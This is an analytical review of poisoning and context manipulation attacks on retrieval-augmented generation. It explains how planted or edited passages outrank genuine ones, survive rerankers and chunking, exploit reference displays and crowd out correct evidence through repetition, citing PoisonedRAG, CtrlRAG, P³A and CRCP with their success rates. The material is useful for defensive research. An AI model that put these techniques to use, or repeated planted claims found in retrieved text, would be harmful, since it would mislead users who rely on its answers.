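# Context manipulation attacks on retrieval-augmented generation: how misleading documents come to dominate the prompt

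## How retrieved documents become a prompt, and where an attacker can interfere

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents for a question and passes them to a language model, which uses them to answer. Without retrieval, the model answers from its training data, which may be out of date and will rarely include a company's handbook or a hospital's guidelines. Researchers at Facebook (now Meta) introduced RAG in 2020. The main alternative was fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new material. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) attributes RAG's success over fine-tuning to its low cost and up-to-date answers.

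The same arrangement gives anyone who can write into the document collection some influence over the answers. In a context manipulation attack, misleading documents dominate the prompt, which is the full text the model reads before it answers, even though the collection also contains correct evidence. An attacker can exploit most of the steps between a stored document and a finished prompt.

### From documents to a ranked list

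Before anyone asks a question, the system splits every document into passages (many papers call them chunks), because whole documents are too long to compare with a question or to quote in full. Mu and colleagues warn that long passages can scatter the model's attention, while short ones can break up the sense of the text. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the documentation for the company's search service, gives a default of 800 tokens (words or pieces of words) per passage. Neighbouring passages overlap by 400 tokens, so most of a long file is stored twice.

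An embedding model then turns each passage into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. The passages and their vectors make up the index, the searchable store of everything the system can fetch.

When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector as well. The retriever scores every passage against the question and returns the best *k*. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write this step as

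R(q, D) = Top-k { σ(E(q), E(D_i)) }

where q is the question, D_i runs over the stored texts, E is the embedding model and σ is a measure of similarity. A common choice for σ is cosine similarity: the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It reaches 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

An example in OpenAI's documentation scores three candidates for similarity to the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 scores highest, at 65%, while one about eating a moon cake gets 28%. Word overlap would reverse the order, with 0% for the landing and 40% for the cake. So the retriever does well at finding text on the right subject, but the score doesn't measure truth. A sentence that put the landing in 1971 would probably score about as well.

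Production systems add steps to basic retrieval. OpenAI's file search tool rewrites the question, splits a complex one into several searches, and runs a keyword search alongside the vector search. It then applies a reranker, a slower and more accurate model that re-scores the retriever's short list. Microsoft's *Agentic retrieval overview* describes a similar system, which breaks the question into subqueries, reranks the results of each one separately, and merges the best. These steps change which passages reach the prompt, and they mean an attacker's document has to score well with more than one model.

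### Packing

Tran and colleagues write the final step as y = F(q, R(q, D), P), where the generator F, the language model, takes the question q, the retrieved set R(q, D) and the operator's instructions P, and produces the answer y. In this notation the retrieved set goes straight into the model, but real systems usually pack it first. Packing means choosing, ordering and cutting retrieved passages to fit the token budget, which is the maximum number of tokens of retrieved text that the prompt may hold.

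Something has to happen when the next passage on the list is too long for the space that remains. There are three simple rules:

- Stop. Packing ends at the first passage that does not fit.
- Skip. The system leaves that passage out and tries the next one.
- Cut. The system keeps as much of the passage as the remaining space allows.

Suppose the budget is 1,000 tokens and the passages, in rank order, are 400, 700, 300 and 200 tokens long. Each of the three rules produces a different prompt from this list.

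| Rule | What enters the prompt | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | First passage only | 400 |
| Skip | First, third and fourth passages | 900 |
| Cut | First passage and the opening 600 tokens of the second | 1,000 |

The stop rule excludes the 700-token passage and everything ranked below it. The skip rule excludes only that passage. Under the cut rule, the passage takes up more than half of the prompt. An attacker choosing how long to make a document would want to know which rule the system follows.

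Published code and documentation show variants of all three. The demonstration program in freeCodeCamp's *How to Handle Small Context Window Limits in RAG Systems* prints which passages it included and skipped for each question. The code in bthek1's developer notes, *Context Assembly for RAG*, combines two of the rules. It trims an oversized passage to fit the remaining space, if a useful amount is left, and then stops. The cloud service in Microsoft's *Query a knowledge base using the retrieve action or MCP endpoint* lets the operator cap both documents and tokens, and applies whichever cap it reaches first. Microsoft doesn't specify whether the service stops or skips. It does say that a document too big for the budget can drop out even when it is the most relevant one found, and therefore advises operators to index long documents as smaller passages.

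Some newer systems do not fix the number of passages. *AdaGATE* (2026) ranks candidates by estimated usefulness, finds the largest drop between neighbours, and concentrates on the passages above the drop plus a buffer of two. It then adds passages until it reaches the token budget, so the number of passages depends on their length.

Packing loses evidence even without an attacker. *Recall Is Not Enough* (Bala, 2026) compared what a system retrieves with what reaches the prompt, using HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining several documents. In cases where the retriever had found every document needed, the answer was missing from the packed text 27% of the time. The model's answer matched the reference exactly in 50% of cases when the answer was in the packed text and in 11% when it was not. A minority of the 27% are paraphrases that the string-matching test missed, so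 the true loss is somewhat smaller.

The setting was also extreme, with a small model of 3 billion parameters and a budget of 160 tokens. OpenAI's file search defaults allow up to 20 passages of 800 tokens, or 16,000 tokens, and a system with that much room will lose answers far less often. The distinction still applies to such systems, though. Recall, the usual measure of a retriever, is the share of relevant documents that appear in the retrieved set, so a system can have perfect recall even when the answer never reaches the model.

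A larger token budget does not remove the problem if one subject can take all of it. GraphRAG, a system that organises text around the people, places and things it mentions, fills its prompt in rank order until it reaches a limit. *GraphRAG Local Search Text Unit Selection Strategy*, by the developer eyanpen, gives a hypothetical example in which someone asks how chamazulene, a compound found in chamomile, reduces inflammation. The top-ranked subject is chamomile, which has 50 text fragments. About 20 fragments fit into the 6,000-token limit, and all of them are general material on chamomile, so the three fragments relevant to the question never reach the model. These documents were not written to mislead, but an attacker would only have to produce the same crowding on purpose.

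### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker considered here can add documents to the collection or edit existing ones, but does not control the language model, the user's question, or the operator's prompt (the standing instructions written by whoever runs the system). A public web page, an open wiki or a shared folder may be all the attacker needs to get a document indexed. The central problem of the field, according to *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is that an attacker can steer the answer without touching the model or anything the user types.

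A misleading passage is one that the attacker has written or altered to produce a wrong or slanted answer. A genuine passage is one the attacker has not touched, whether or not it contains the answer. Mu and colleagues set two conditions for success. The misleading passage has to resemble the question closely enough for the retriever to return it, and once in the prompt it has to be persuasive enough to override what the model learned in training. Packing happens between retrieval and answering, and it gives the attacker a second way to succeed. A misleading passage can put a rival claim in the prompt, which is a statement that gives a different answer to the same question, and leave the model to choose. It can also cause displacement, which keeps a genuine passage out of the prompt by taking its rank or its space, so that the prompt contains no competing answer.

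*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) studies an adversary with nearly the opposite powers, who can rewrite passages after retrieval, for instance through a compromised cache, but cannot change which passages the system retrieves. Such experiments show how a model responds to corrupted evidence already in its prompt, but not how difficult it is to get the evidence there, which is often the harder part for an outsider.

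Attackers also differ in how much they know. In what Tran and colleagues call the white-box setting, the attacker has the retriever's internal parameters and can calculate which wording changes will raise a passage's score. A black-box attacker lacks these parameters and has to work from the system's observable behaviour or write text that stays close to the likely question. A gray-box attacker falls between the two and can send text to the embedding model and read the vectors it returns. The white-box setting is plausible because many systems, including Bala's, use retrievers that anyone can download, and an attacker who guesses the right one has its parameters.

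The difficulty of an attack also depends on whether the attacker knows the question. Xu and colleagues distinguish attacks on a fixed list of questions, known in advance, from attacks on whatever people may later ask about a particular person, product or topic. Attacks on a fixed list are easier to carry out and to measure, but attackers outside the laboratory more often face open-ended questions, since users phrase things as they like.

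### Four named strategies and few direct measurements

A June 2026 survey by Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gives the clearest list of ways to dominate a prompt. It names four strategies without defining them at any length:

- Ranking exploitation: writing a passage so that the retriever or reranker scores it above genuine ones.
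- Semantic saturation: filling the retrieved set with several passages that make the same claim.
- Length domination: using long text to take up most of the token budget or of the prompt.
- Instruction overshadowing: retrieved text outweighing the operator's instructions, by issuing its own or by sheer volume.

Palanisamy and colleagues add that such attacks are hard to detect, because each document may look harmless and relevant on its own. The harm comes from the documents and the packing rule together. This is plausible and fits the chamomile case, but their survey doesn't test the claim or any of the four strategies. The works they cite here are a controlled study by Su and colleagues of poisoning (planting misleading documents in the index), a paper on black-box attacks through prompt injection, and "Lost in the middle", a study of how a passage's position in the prompt affects its use.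 None of the three is mainly about packing rules, and Palanisamy and colleagues themselves call this stage "underexplored".

The wider literature also contains few direct measurements of attacks on packing. Xu and colleagues sorted 64 attack papers by the first point at which each attack intervenes. In 42 of them, the attacker plants material before retrieval, as in PoisonedRAG, the best-known attack of this type. Five papers manipulate the retrieval step, 16 extract private data, and one starts from the retrieved text inside the prompt. This sorting exaggerates the imbalance, since a paper that plants a document in order to exploit the prompt later still counts among the 42. Most evidence about the four strategies comes from experiments that vary one ingredient at a time, such as the number of misleading passages or their position.

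### Two measures and a worked example

Most of these experiments report an attack success rate, the share of targeted questions that receive the attacker's chosen answer. Palanisamy and colleagues caution that papers define success differently, so rates from two studies may not be comparable. The accompanying measure is clean accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly when there is no attack. It provides a baseline for the system and shows how much a defence reduces normal performance, since a filter that discards half of all passages may stop attacks but also ruin ordinary answers.

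Attack success rate and accuracy under attack need not add up to 100%. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in normal use (80% clean accuracy). Under attack, it gives the attacker's answer to 60 (a 60% attack success rate) and the correct answer to 25 (25% accuracy under attack), and for the remaining 15 it declines or says something else. Neither figure shows whether the correct evidence was in the prompt when the model went wrong. Palanisamy and colleagues list a measure that would help, the evidence survival rate, which is the share of legitimate documents that stay in the prompt under attack. They note that poisoning benchmarks have not yet standardised it.

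A small invented case makes the mechanics easier to follow. A user asks when a certain bridge opened. The true answer is 1931, and an attacker wants the system to reply 1938. The system takes the top 5 passages within a budget of 2,000 tokens. Before the attacker does anything, the five best passages in the index are all genuine:

| Passage | Score | Tokens | States the opening date? |
|---|---|---|---|
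| A | 0.78 | 400 | Yes, 1931 |
| B | 0.74 | 400 | Yes, 1931 |
| C | 0.71 | 400 | No |
| D | 0.69 | 400 | No |
| E | 0.66 | 400 | No |

The five passages fill the budget exactly, so all three packing rules produce the same prompt, which contains 1931 twice and no other date. Although all five passages are about the right bridge, C, D and E don't answer the question. A new passage that scores above 0.66 takes E's place on the list. If it has 400 tokens or fewer, A to D all stay in the prompt, which then contains one statement of 1938 and two of 1931.

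## Getting a misleading document ranked above genuine ones

In the bridge example, a passage that dates the opening to 1938 enters the prompt if it scores above 0.66, and the wrong date barely lowers its score. The retriever's embedding model is typically trained on questions paired with relevant passages, so it places a passage close to the questions that passage might answer. Sentences giving 1938 and 1931 fit the same question and will usually get similar vectors. The retriever also scores each passage separately. Even if four genuine passages agree on 1931, that does not lower the score of a fifth passage that gives 1938.

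In ranking exploitation, an attacker writes a passage with one particular question in mind. Genuine authors rarely do this, so the attacker's passage can often resemble the question more closely than theirs.

### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

The attack that most later work builds on dates from 2024. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, assumed an attacker who can add a few texts to the index but cannot read the rest of it or query the language model. The attacker picks M questions Q_1 to Q_M and a wrong answer R_i for each, then looks for the set of planted texts Γ that solves

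max_Γ (1/M) Σ_i 1[ LLM(Q_i, E(Q_i, D ∪ Γ)) = R_i ]

D is the existing collection, and E(Q_i, D ∪ Γ) is the set of *k* texts the retriever returns from the enlarged collection. 1[·] equals 1 when the model gives the attacker's answer and 0 otherwise, so the quantity to maximise is the attack success rate.

An attacker who can't query the model can't solve this problem directly. Zou and colleagues therefore replaced it with two conditions on each planted text, which Mu and colleagues also list in their survey. The retrieval condition requires the text to be among the top *k* results for its question. The generation condition requires the model to give the attacker's answer when that text is its only context.

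A text that merely repeats the question ranks very high but contains no answer, so Zou and colleagues built each text from two parts. The first, about 30 words long, makes the false claim, and the second raises the similarity score. In the black-box version, the second part is the question itself, because they reasoned that nothing resembles a question more. In the white-box version, they used the retriever's parameters to adjust the second part's wording.

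The researchers tested the attack on 100 factual questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia. They added five planted texts per question to an index of 2,681,468 genuine ones. Contriever, a freely available retrieval model, returned five texts for each question. Google's PaLM 2 answered 70% of the questions correctly without the attack. Under the black-box attack, it gave the attacker's answer to 97% of them. The rate was 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO, a collection of web search questions. GPT-4 also gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the Natural Questions set, or 92% when the researchers judged the answers by hand. PaLM 2 and GPT-4 are now several generations old.

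Zou and colleagues compared their attack with others that target only one of the two conditions, or neither in particular. They planted five texts and retrieved five, so the share of planted texts that the retriever found is also the share of the retrieved set that those texts occupied.

| Planted text | Share of retrieved set, Natural Questions | Attack success, Natural Questions | Attack success, HotpotQA |
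|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% | 6% |
| Random characters tuned to the retriever | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| Text tuned to the language model only | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| An instruction to give the wrong answer | 73% | 62% | 93% |
| The false claim alone | 48% | 69% | 100% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 96% | 97% | 99% |

The retriever returned the texts in the first two rows almost every time, but they gave the model nothing false to repeat. It never returned the texts in the third row. The false claim alone did much better than any of them. On HotpotQA it slightly outperformed the full attack, because a claim that names the right people and places was already close enough to the question to make up 99% of the retrieved set. Adding the question helped only on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, where the false claim alone made up 48% and 36% of the set.

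The 97% result comes from a test in which the attacker's texts made up 96% of the retrieved set, so the model had almost no genuine text to read. It shows that five planted texts can push nearly everything else in an index of millions out of the retrieved set. It is only weak evidence of what a model does when it reads both a false claim and a true one. Zou and colleagues' tests with fewer planted texts are more informative on that point.

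### What retrievers reward besides an answer

Repeating the question is a crude way to gain rank, and retrievers have other weaknesses. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) measured several of them in dense retrievers, which compare vectors. They took questions and answers from facts that annotators had marked in Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia articles. One such fact might be where a person studied. Each test used 250 questions. For each question, they built two versions of a document that differed in one feature and checked which version the retriever scored higher.

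In four of these tests both versions contained the answer, so a perfect retriever would have had little reason to separate them. The retrievers consistently gave higher scores to:

- short text, when the longer version had the same answer sentence plus further material;
- text with the answer sentence at the start instead of further down;
- text that spelled a name exactly as the question did, when the other version used a variant of the same name;
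- text that repeated the name in the question more often.

Fayyaz and colleagues attribute the advantage of short text to how a retriever compresses a whole passage into a single vector. Every sentence contributes to that vector, so unrelated sentences dilute the one relevant to the query.

A further test compared a document that contained the answer with one that mentioned the right subject but not the answer. Most retrievers scored the document with the answer higher, though the margin was often less clear than for brevity or exact spelling. The basic version of Contriever, the default retriever in the PoisonedRAG experiments, scored documents without the answer higher.

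The effects are much larger in combination. Fayyaz and colleagues wrote a short decoy that opened with two mentions of the name and added one sentence about it, but did not contain the answer. The competing document did contain the answer, in the middle of eight sentences from an unrelated document. The eight retrievers they tested ranked the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% (Contriever) to 8.0% (ReasonIR-8B, a much larger model) of pairs. This is a worst case by design, since few real documents bury a fact in text about something else. Still, writing the decoy required no access to any retriever's parameters.

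A false answer was added to the decoy to measure the effect on the models' answers. The retrievers preferred this version to the genuine document every time. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of questions correctly when it read the genuine document. When the models read the decoy with the false answer, their performance was 34% lower than with no document.

Many production systems, including OpenAI's file search, rewrite the user's question before searching, which might weaken these preferences. Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masking or Mitigating?* on six retrievers, using the same kind of document pairs. They measured bias with the t-statistic, the average difference in score between the two versions divided by its standard error. Simple rewriting by a language model cut the average t-statistic by 54%, from 8.72 to 4.02, the largest reduction of any method they tried.

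The improvement vanished when the biases worked together. On the decoy test, the three retrievers for which Goyal and colleagues reported results chose the document with the answer in 0% to 3.6% of pairs after simple rewriting, compared with 0% to 2.0% before. The improvement had been measured by the t-statistic, and rewriting made the scores noisier. Noise increases the standard error, so the t-statistic falls even if the retriever still rewards the same features. The link between a document's score and the position of its answer grew several times stronger after rewriting.

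A method called HyDE did better. A language model writes an imaginary passage that would answer the question, and the system searches with that passage. The search text is then about as long and detailed as a real document, which reduces the advantage of very short ones. HyDE raised accuracy on the decoy test to 20% with one retriever, but only to 2.8% and 4.0% with the other two. The highest accuracy overall, 26%, came from first training the writing model on the article from which the test pair was made. An operator who doesn't know where the answer is can't do that, so accuracy in practice would probably be lower.

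### Text that rides in on a relevant passage

Instead of writing a new document from scratch, an attacker with editing rights can add a sentence to a passage that already ranks well. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, tested both methods on five retrievers, four rerankers and two language models that scored passages for relevance from 0 to 3. They inserted the question into random, unrelated passages, and inserted random, unrelated sentences into relevant passages. The questions came from two public search benchmarks built on MS MARCO.

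| What they inserted | In a retriever's top five | In a reranker's top five | Full marks from GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question, once, at the start of an unrelated passage | 0–18% | 9–37% | 0% |
| The question, three times, in the same place | 34–47% | 43–61% | 0% |
| An unrelated sentence at the start of a relevant passage | 33–66% | 42–74% | 53% |
| An unrelated sentence at the end of a relevant passage | 54–84% | 88–97% | 31% |

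The retrievers ranked each altered passage against the whole collection, and the rerankers ranked it among 100 candidates, so the two columns are not directly comparable. In both, repeating the question in an unrelated passage raises its rank, and adding a sentence to a relevant passage lowers its rank only modestly. Larger models in the same family were not reliably more resistant.

GPT-4o ignored the inserted questions completely, but it often gave full marks to relevant passages with a stray sentence in them. It did so even more often when Tamber and Lin had GPT-4o write the relevant passage before they added the sentence, giving full marks to between 93% and 100% of those passages, depending on their length. This makes sense because a relevance judge has to decide whether a passage answers the question, and a passage can do that while also containing something else.

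The study shows that almost any text can enter the prompt as part of a genuine passage. The inserted sentences were random, so it doesn't show that anyone would get a wrong answer from them. In the bridge example, an attacker who can edit passage A doesn't need to outrank it, because a sentence added at the end would probably leave its rank nearly unchanged. The passage would then contain both its original claim and a rival one, and any method that treats A as reliable because of its rank would treat the added sentence as reliable too.

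### How much a reranker helps

A retriever has to compute its passage vectors before anyone asks a question, whereas a reranker processes the question and passage together, so it can check whether the passage answers the question. Tamber and Lin's results suggest that this does little to stop an attacker. A 2026 paper is more favourable about rerankers as a defence, with an important qualification.

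Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, planted five texts for each of 500 questions from Natural Questions. The retriever returned 100 candidates, a reranker chose the best five, and Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, wrote the answer. The two rerankers, MiniLM and ELECTRA, had been fine-tuned on ordinary questions, with no examples of attacks. The table gives attack success rates.

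| Attack | No reranker | MiniLM | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to give the wrong answer | 67.2% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| CorruptRAG-AS, which calls the correct answer outdated | 85.8% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
| The false claim alone | 37.0% | 27.6% | 30.2% |
| P²A, new in this paper | 91.8% | 63.0% | 66.8% |
| P³A, new in this paper | 82.2% | 72.2% | 71.0% |

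The reranker appears to defend very well against the older attacks without reducing clean accuracy, which rose slightly from 33.4% to 37.4% with MiniLM. But Yang and colleagues also appended the target question to every candidate, genuine or planted, before reranking, which most systems don't do. The older attacks gain much of their rank by containing the question, so adding it to every passage cancels their advantage.

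The table supports this reading. The false claim alone never contained the question, and it lost little when the reranker was added. PoisonedRAG is roughly that claim with the question in front, and it fell to about the same level. It is unclear how much of the fall comes from the reranker and how much from the appended question, because the main comparison changes both at once. Tamber and Lin used no such step, and a version of MiniLM put unrelated passages containing the question in its top five 37% of the time. An operator who only adds a reranker should therefore expect less protection than the table suggests.

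Yang and colleagues then designed attacks to score well with the reranker. P²A keeps the question at the front but states the false claim directly and confidently, in the style of an encyclopaedia entry that stays on the subject. It needs no access to any model in the target system. P³A starts from the same text and uses the reranker's parameters to find small character changes that raise the score, altering about 1% of the text. With MiniLM as the reranker, P³A texts made up about 84% of the passages that reached the model, compared with 24% for PoisonedRAG. Even a single P³A text succeeded on 58.6% of the questions.

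Results varied with the type of question. With MiniLM and the same language model, P³A succeeded on 73% of HotpotQA questions but only 53% of MS MARCO questions. The character changes also worked against a different reranker. On MS MARCO, texts tuned to MiniLM succeeded 51.4% of the time against ELECTRA, compared with 53.0% against MiniLM. An attacker could therefore tune a text on a public reranker without knowing which one the target uses.

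These attacks work because rerankers give high scores to passages that answer the question clearly, even when the answer is false. A reranker can remove text that looks out of place, such as a stray instruction or a pasted question, but it has no more information about what is true than the retriever does.

### When the attack document gets split

Most attack papers index each planted text whole. Real systems split documents into passages first, and a document written to score well as a unit may not survive the cut. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured the loss with a ratio they call the signal retention rate:

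SRR = max_c s(q, c) / s(q, D_adv)

The numerator is the similarity between the question q and the best single passage c cut from the attack document. The denominator is the similarity between q and the whole document D_adv. A document that stays in one piece has a ratio of 1. When documents were cut into 128-character passages, the median ratio for PoisonedRAG documents was 0.32, so the best passage typically kept about a third of the whole document's score. Two newer attacks, Joint-GCG and RAG Paradox, had similar medians of 0.30 and 0.34.

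On Natural Questions with GPT-4o, PoisonedRAG succeeded 88.2% of the time when the system only retrieved passages, but 13.3% of the time when it also split documents and reranked the passages. The same change reduced Joint-GCG's success rate from 94.3% to 32.2%. The declines were similar with five other language models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max.

These figures probably overstate how much splitting protects an ordinary system. The longest passages Nie and colleagues tested had 512 characters, or around 80 words, and OpenAI's default of 800 tokens is several times longer. The original PoisonedRAG texts, at about 30 words plus the question, would fit within either limit. The PoisonedRAG documents in this study must have been much longer, because they kept only about 0.7 of their score at 512 characters. An attacker can avoid splitting by writing short documents.

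Some of the attack's recorded successes may have been answers that mentioned the false claim alongside the true one. In the retrieval-only test, GPT-4o's responses contained the attacker's answer 88.2% of the time and the correct answer 32.6% of the time. These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least a fifth of the responses must have contained both.

Nie and colleagues then designed an attack, CRCP, that survives splitting. Each part of the document makes the false claim in full, so any fragment can stand alone, and they optimised the text against several passage lengths and a stand-in reranker. With 128-character passages, the best fragment kept a median of 0.81 of the document's score. The attack succeeded 92.2% of the time in the full system with GPT-4o on Natural Questions. It was weaker against late chunking, in which the embedding model reads the whole document before the system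 divides it, so each passage's vector also reflects the surrounding text. With 128-character passages, success rates under late chunking were mostly between 70% and 77%, about ten points lower than with ordinary splitting.

It is hard to say which part of the optimisation matters most. The paper describes the reranker term as the most important because success falls to 55.8% without it, but its results table shows a bigger fall, to 43.4%, without the term for coherence within each passage. This doesn't affect the main finding that an attacker who expects the document to be split into passages can prepare for it.

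### What the attacker has to know about the retriever

White-box access, where the attacker has the retriever's parameters, clearly helps with ranking a misleading document above genuine ones, but the gain often disappears by the time the model answers.

In two sets of tests of PoisonedRAG, getting more planted texts retrieved did not make the attack more successful. In Zou and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, planted texts made up 96% of the retrieved set with the black-box version and 100% with the white-box version, but both versions succeeded 97% of the time. When Yang and colleagues ran both without a reranker, the white-box texts took 96% of the retrieved set and the black-box texts 91%, yet Llama 3 8B gave the attacker's answer only 44.2% of the time with the white-box version, compared with 72.6% with the black-box version. Zou and colleagues suspect that tuning the words to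 the retriever slightly damages their meaning. The black-box version also places the question right next to the false answer, which may make the answer easier for a model to pick up.

An attacker without access to the target's retriever can get much of the same effect with a public embedding model. In *Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG*, Li, Zhang and Zhang (2025) replaced individual words in genuine passages, keeping each passage close to the question while making the correct answer less likely. They measured closeness with the target's own retriever in the white-box setting and with the public model Sentence-BERT in the black-box setting. On Natural Questions, 66% to 79% of the black-box passages scored higher than the genuine ones, compared with 84% to 100% of the white-box passages, depending on which language model did the rewriting. Accuracy fell by about the same amount in both settings,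 from 82% to between 45% and 68% in the black-box setting and to between 50% and 71% in the white-box setting. When the black-box attack did not start from genuine passages, 66% to 75% of its passages still scored higher than the genuine ones, and accuracy fell to between 52% and 79%.

The exact wording of the question matters less than PoisonedRAG's design suggests. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased each question before retrieval, P³A's success rate on Natural Questions dropped from 72.2% to 63.8%, and PoisonedRAG's from 34.8% to 30.4%. The attacker still has to guess the subject and what people will ask about it.

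Many systems display the passages behind an answer so that users can check them. *CtrlRAG* (Sui, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses this display as feedback for an attack. The attacker plants a passage, asks the target question, and looks at where the passage appears in the list of references. The attacker then makes small changes to the wording and keeps those that move the passage up and leave the false claim intact. The attacker doesn't need access to the retriever's parameters or scores.

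With five planted passages per question, CtrlRAG succeeded on 88% to 92% of MS MARCO questions across five commercial language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The black-box version of PoisonedRAG, which uses no feedback, succeeded on 60% to 80% of the same questions. When the system showed its references without their order, CtrlRAG's rate fell to between 62% and 80%. Hiding the order removed most of CtrlRAG's advantage on these questions, and it makes little difference to users who only want to check a source.

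CtrlRAG's success on Natural Questions varied widely with the language model, from 90% with the two DeepSeek models to 48% with Claude 3.5. Sui and colleagues report that a system could sometimes answer correctly even when every passage in the prompt was malicious, because the model had learned the answer in training. Claude 3.5 did this especially well, but it had less learned knowledge to use on the MS MARCO questions, many of which ask for figures.

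Using this kind of feedback also takes time, because the attacker has to edit the planted passages repeatedly and wait for each change to appear in the references. The wait is short if the system indexes new text within minutes. If it rebuilds its index once a week, each round of edits takes a week, and an attacker may do better to write one good passage using a public retriever and leave it in place.

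## Filling the retrieved set with passages that agree

An attacker who can get one passage into the retrieved set can often get several in, because the same method will usually work again. Planting several passages that agree (semantic saturation) takes places in the top *k* from genuine ones, and the model may treat the agreement as confirmation.

Suppose the attacker in the bridge example plants five passages of 400 tokens each, all dating the opening to 1938, with scores from 0.79 to 0.83. Passage A, the best genuine one, scores 0.78 and drops to sixth place. The system takes only five passages, so A never reaches the prompt, and neither does B, the other passage that gives 1931. With fewer planted passages, some genuine text survives:

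| Planted passages | Genuine passages in the prompt | Statements of 1938 | Statements of 1931 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C, D, E | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | A, B, C | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | A, B | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | A | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | None | 5 | 0 |

The first three planted passages displace only C, D and E, which never gave the date. Both passages that give 1931 are still in the prompt, so the attack works only if the model is swayed by three statements against two. The fourth and fifth planted passages displace those two, leaving only what the model learned in training to contradict 1938.

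### How success rises with the number of planted passages

Zou and colleagues measured this progression for PoisonedRAG by varying how many of the five retrieved texts were planted. The table gives attack success rates for the black-box version.

| Planted texts among five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
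| MS MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded almost half the time with one planted text among four genuine ones. A second planted text raised the success rate by 28 percentage points, and each later one added 10 or fewer. An attacker with limited effort available would therefore gain most from the first two.

PaLM 2 got some of these questions wrong even without an attack, so a single planted text probably did not always contradict another claim. Each additional planted text also replaced a genuine one, so the figures combine the effect of removing genuine texts with any effect of repetition. Separating the two requires experiments that add copies without removing anything.

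Zou and colleagues also varied *k* while keeping the number of planted texts at five. Success stayed high while *k* was five or less, because nearly all the retrieved texts were planted. When *k* exceeded five, the additional texts were genuine and success fell, but slowly. At *k* = 50, when about a tenth of the retrieved texts were planted, the attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions in the black-box version and 43% in the white-box version. Planting more than five texts raised the success rate again.

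Retrieving more text helps the defender only to the extent that the attacker doesn't add more too. With OpenAI's default limit of 20 passages, five planted ones would make up a quarter of the retrieved set, and filling it would take 20. Short passages from a language model cost very little, so having to write 20 is unlikely to deter anyone who can add documents freely.

### Counting one source as many

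Agreement between sources is good evidence when the sources are independent. Bayes' rule gives the reason:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR_1 × LR_2 × … × LR_n

Here LR_i, the likelihood ratio of report i, is the probability of seeing that report if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the reports are independent given whether the claim is true, so that an error in one does not make an error in another more likely. *Split the Labor* (2026) uses the same rule in logarithmic form, starting from the prior log-odds and adding one term per source. The method groups sources that depend on one another and discounts the total within each group.

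Suppose two readers start from even odds on a claim and see five copies of one report that favours it by 3 to 1. A reader who treats the copies as independent counts the same evidence five times, multiplying the odds by 3 each time, and reaches 243 to 1, or 99.6% confidence. A reader who recognises that the copies share a single source reaches only 3 to 1, or 75%.

Double counting can reverse a conclusion as well as inflate it. With three planted passages in the bridge example, the prompt contains three statements of 1938 and two of 1931. Suppose each passage favours its own date by 3 to 1, and that A and B come from independent sources. If the reader counts the planted passages separately, they give odds of 27 to 1 for 1938. A and B together give 9 to 1 for 1931, so 1938 is ahead by 3 to 1. If the reader counts the planted passages once, they give only 3 to 1 for 1938, and 1931 is ahead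 by 3 to 1.

Even 3 to 1 gives the planted passages too much weight, because the attacker would have written 1938 whatever the true date was. A reader who knew this would disregard them. The model usually can't detect it, so the realistic goal is for it to identify the passages' common origin and count the claim once.

### Repetition against a more trusted source

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether 13 open models are swayed by a majority of sources or simply by seeing the same text more than once. They used invented people, places and organisations so that the models could not rely on learned facts. Each prompt contained tables that disagreed about one detail, such as someone's nationality, and asked the model to choose between the two values. When the researchers attributed one table to a government agency and the other to a social media user, the models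 tended to favour the agency.

The researchers then strengthened the social media side in three ways and measured the average change in the models' preference, in percentage points of probability.

| Support for the social media version | Change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 |
| The same user's table, printed twice | 30.0 |

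Two separate user tables reversed the preference for the government in all 13 models. So did printing one user's table twice, which added no source or information. Naming a second user on a single table changed little, and the models still preferred the government. Most of the apparent effect of a majority therefore came from the repeated text. The government's table stayed in the prompt throughout, so displacement can't explain the result.

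Schuster and colleagues also told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to be swayed by repetition alone. This weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original preference. Further training worked better. They trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to give the same answer with and without a repeated table, and also instructed it to consider credibility. The effect of repetition on the choice between government and social media sources fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

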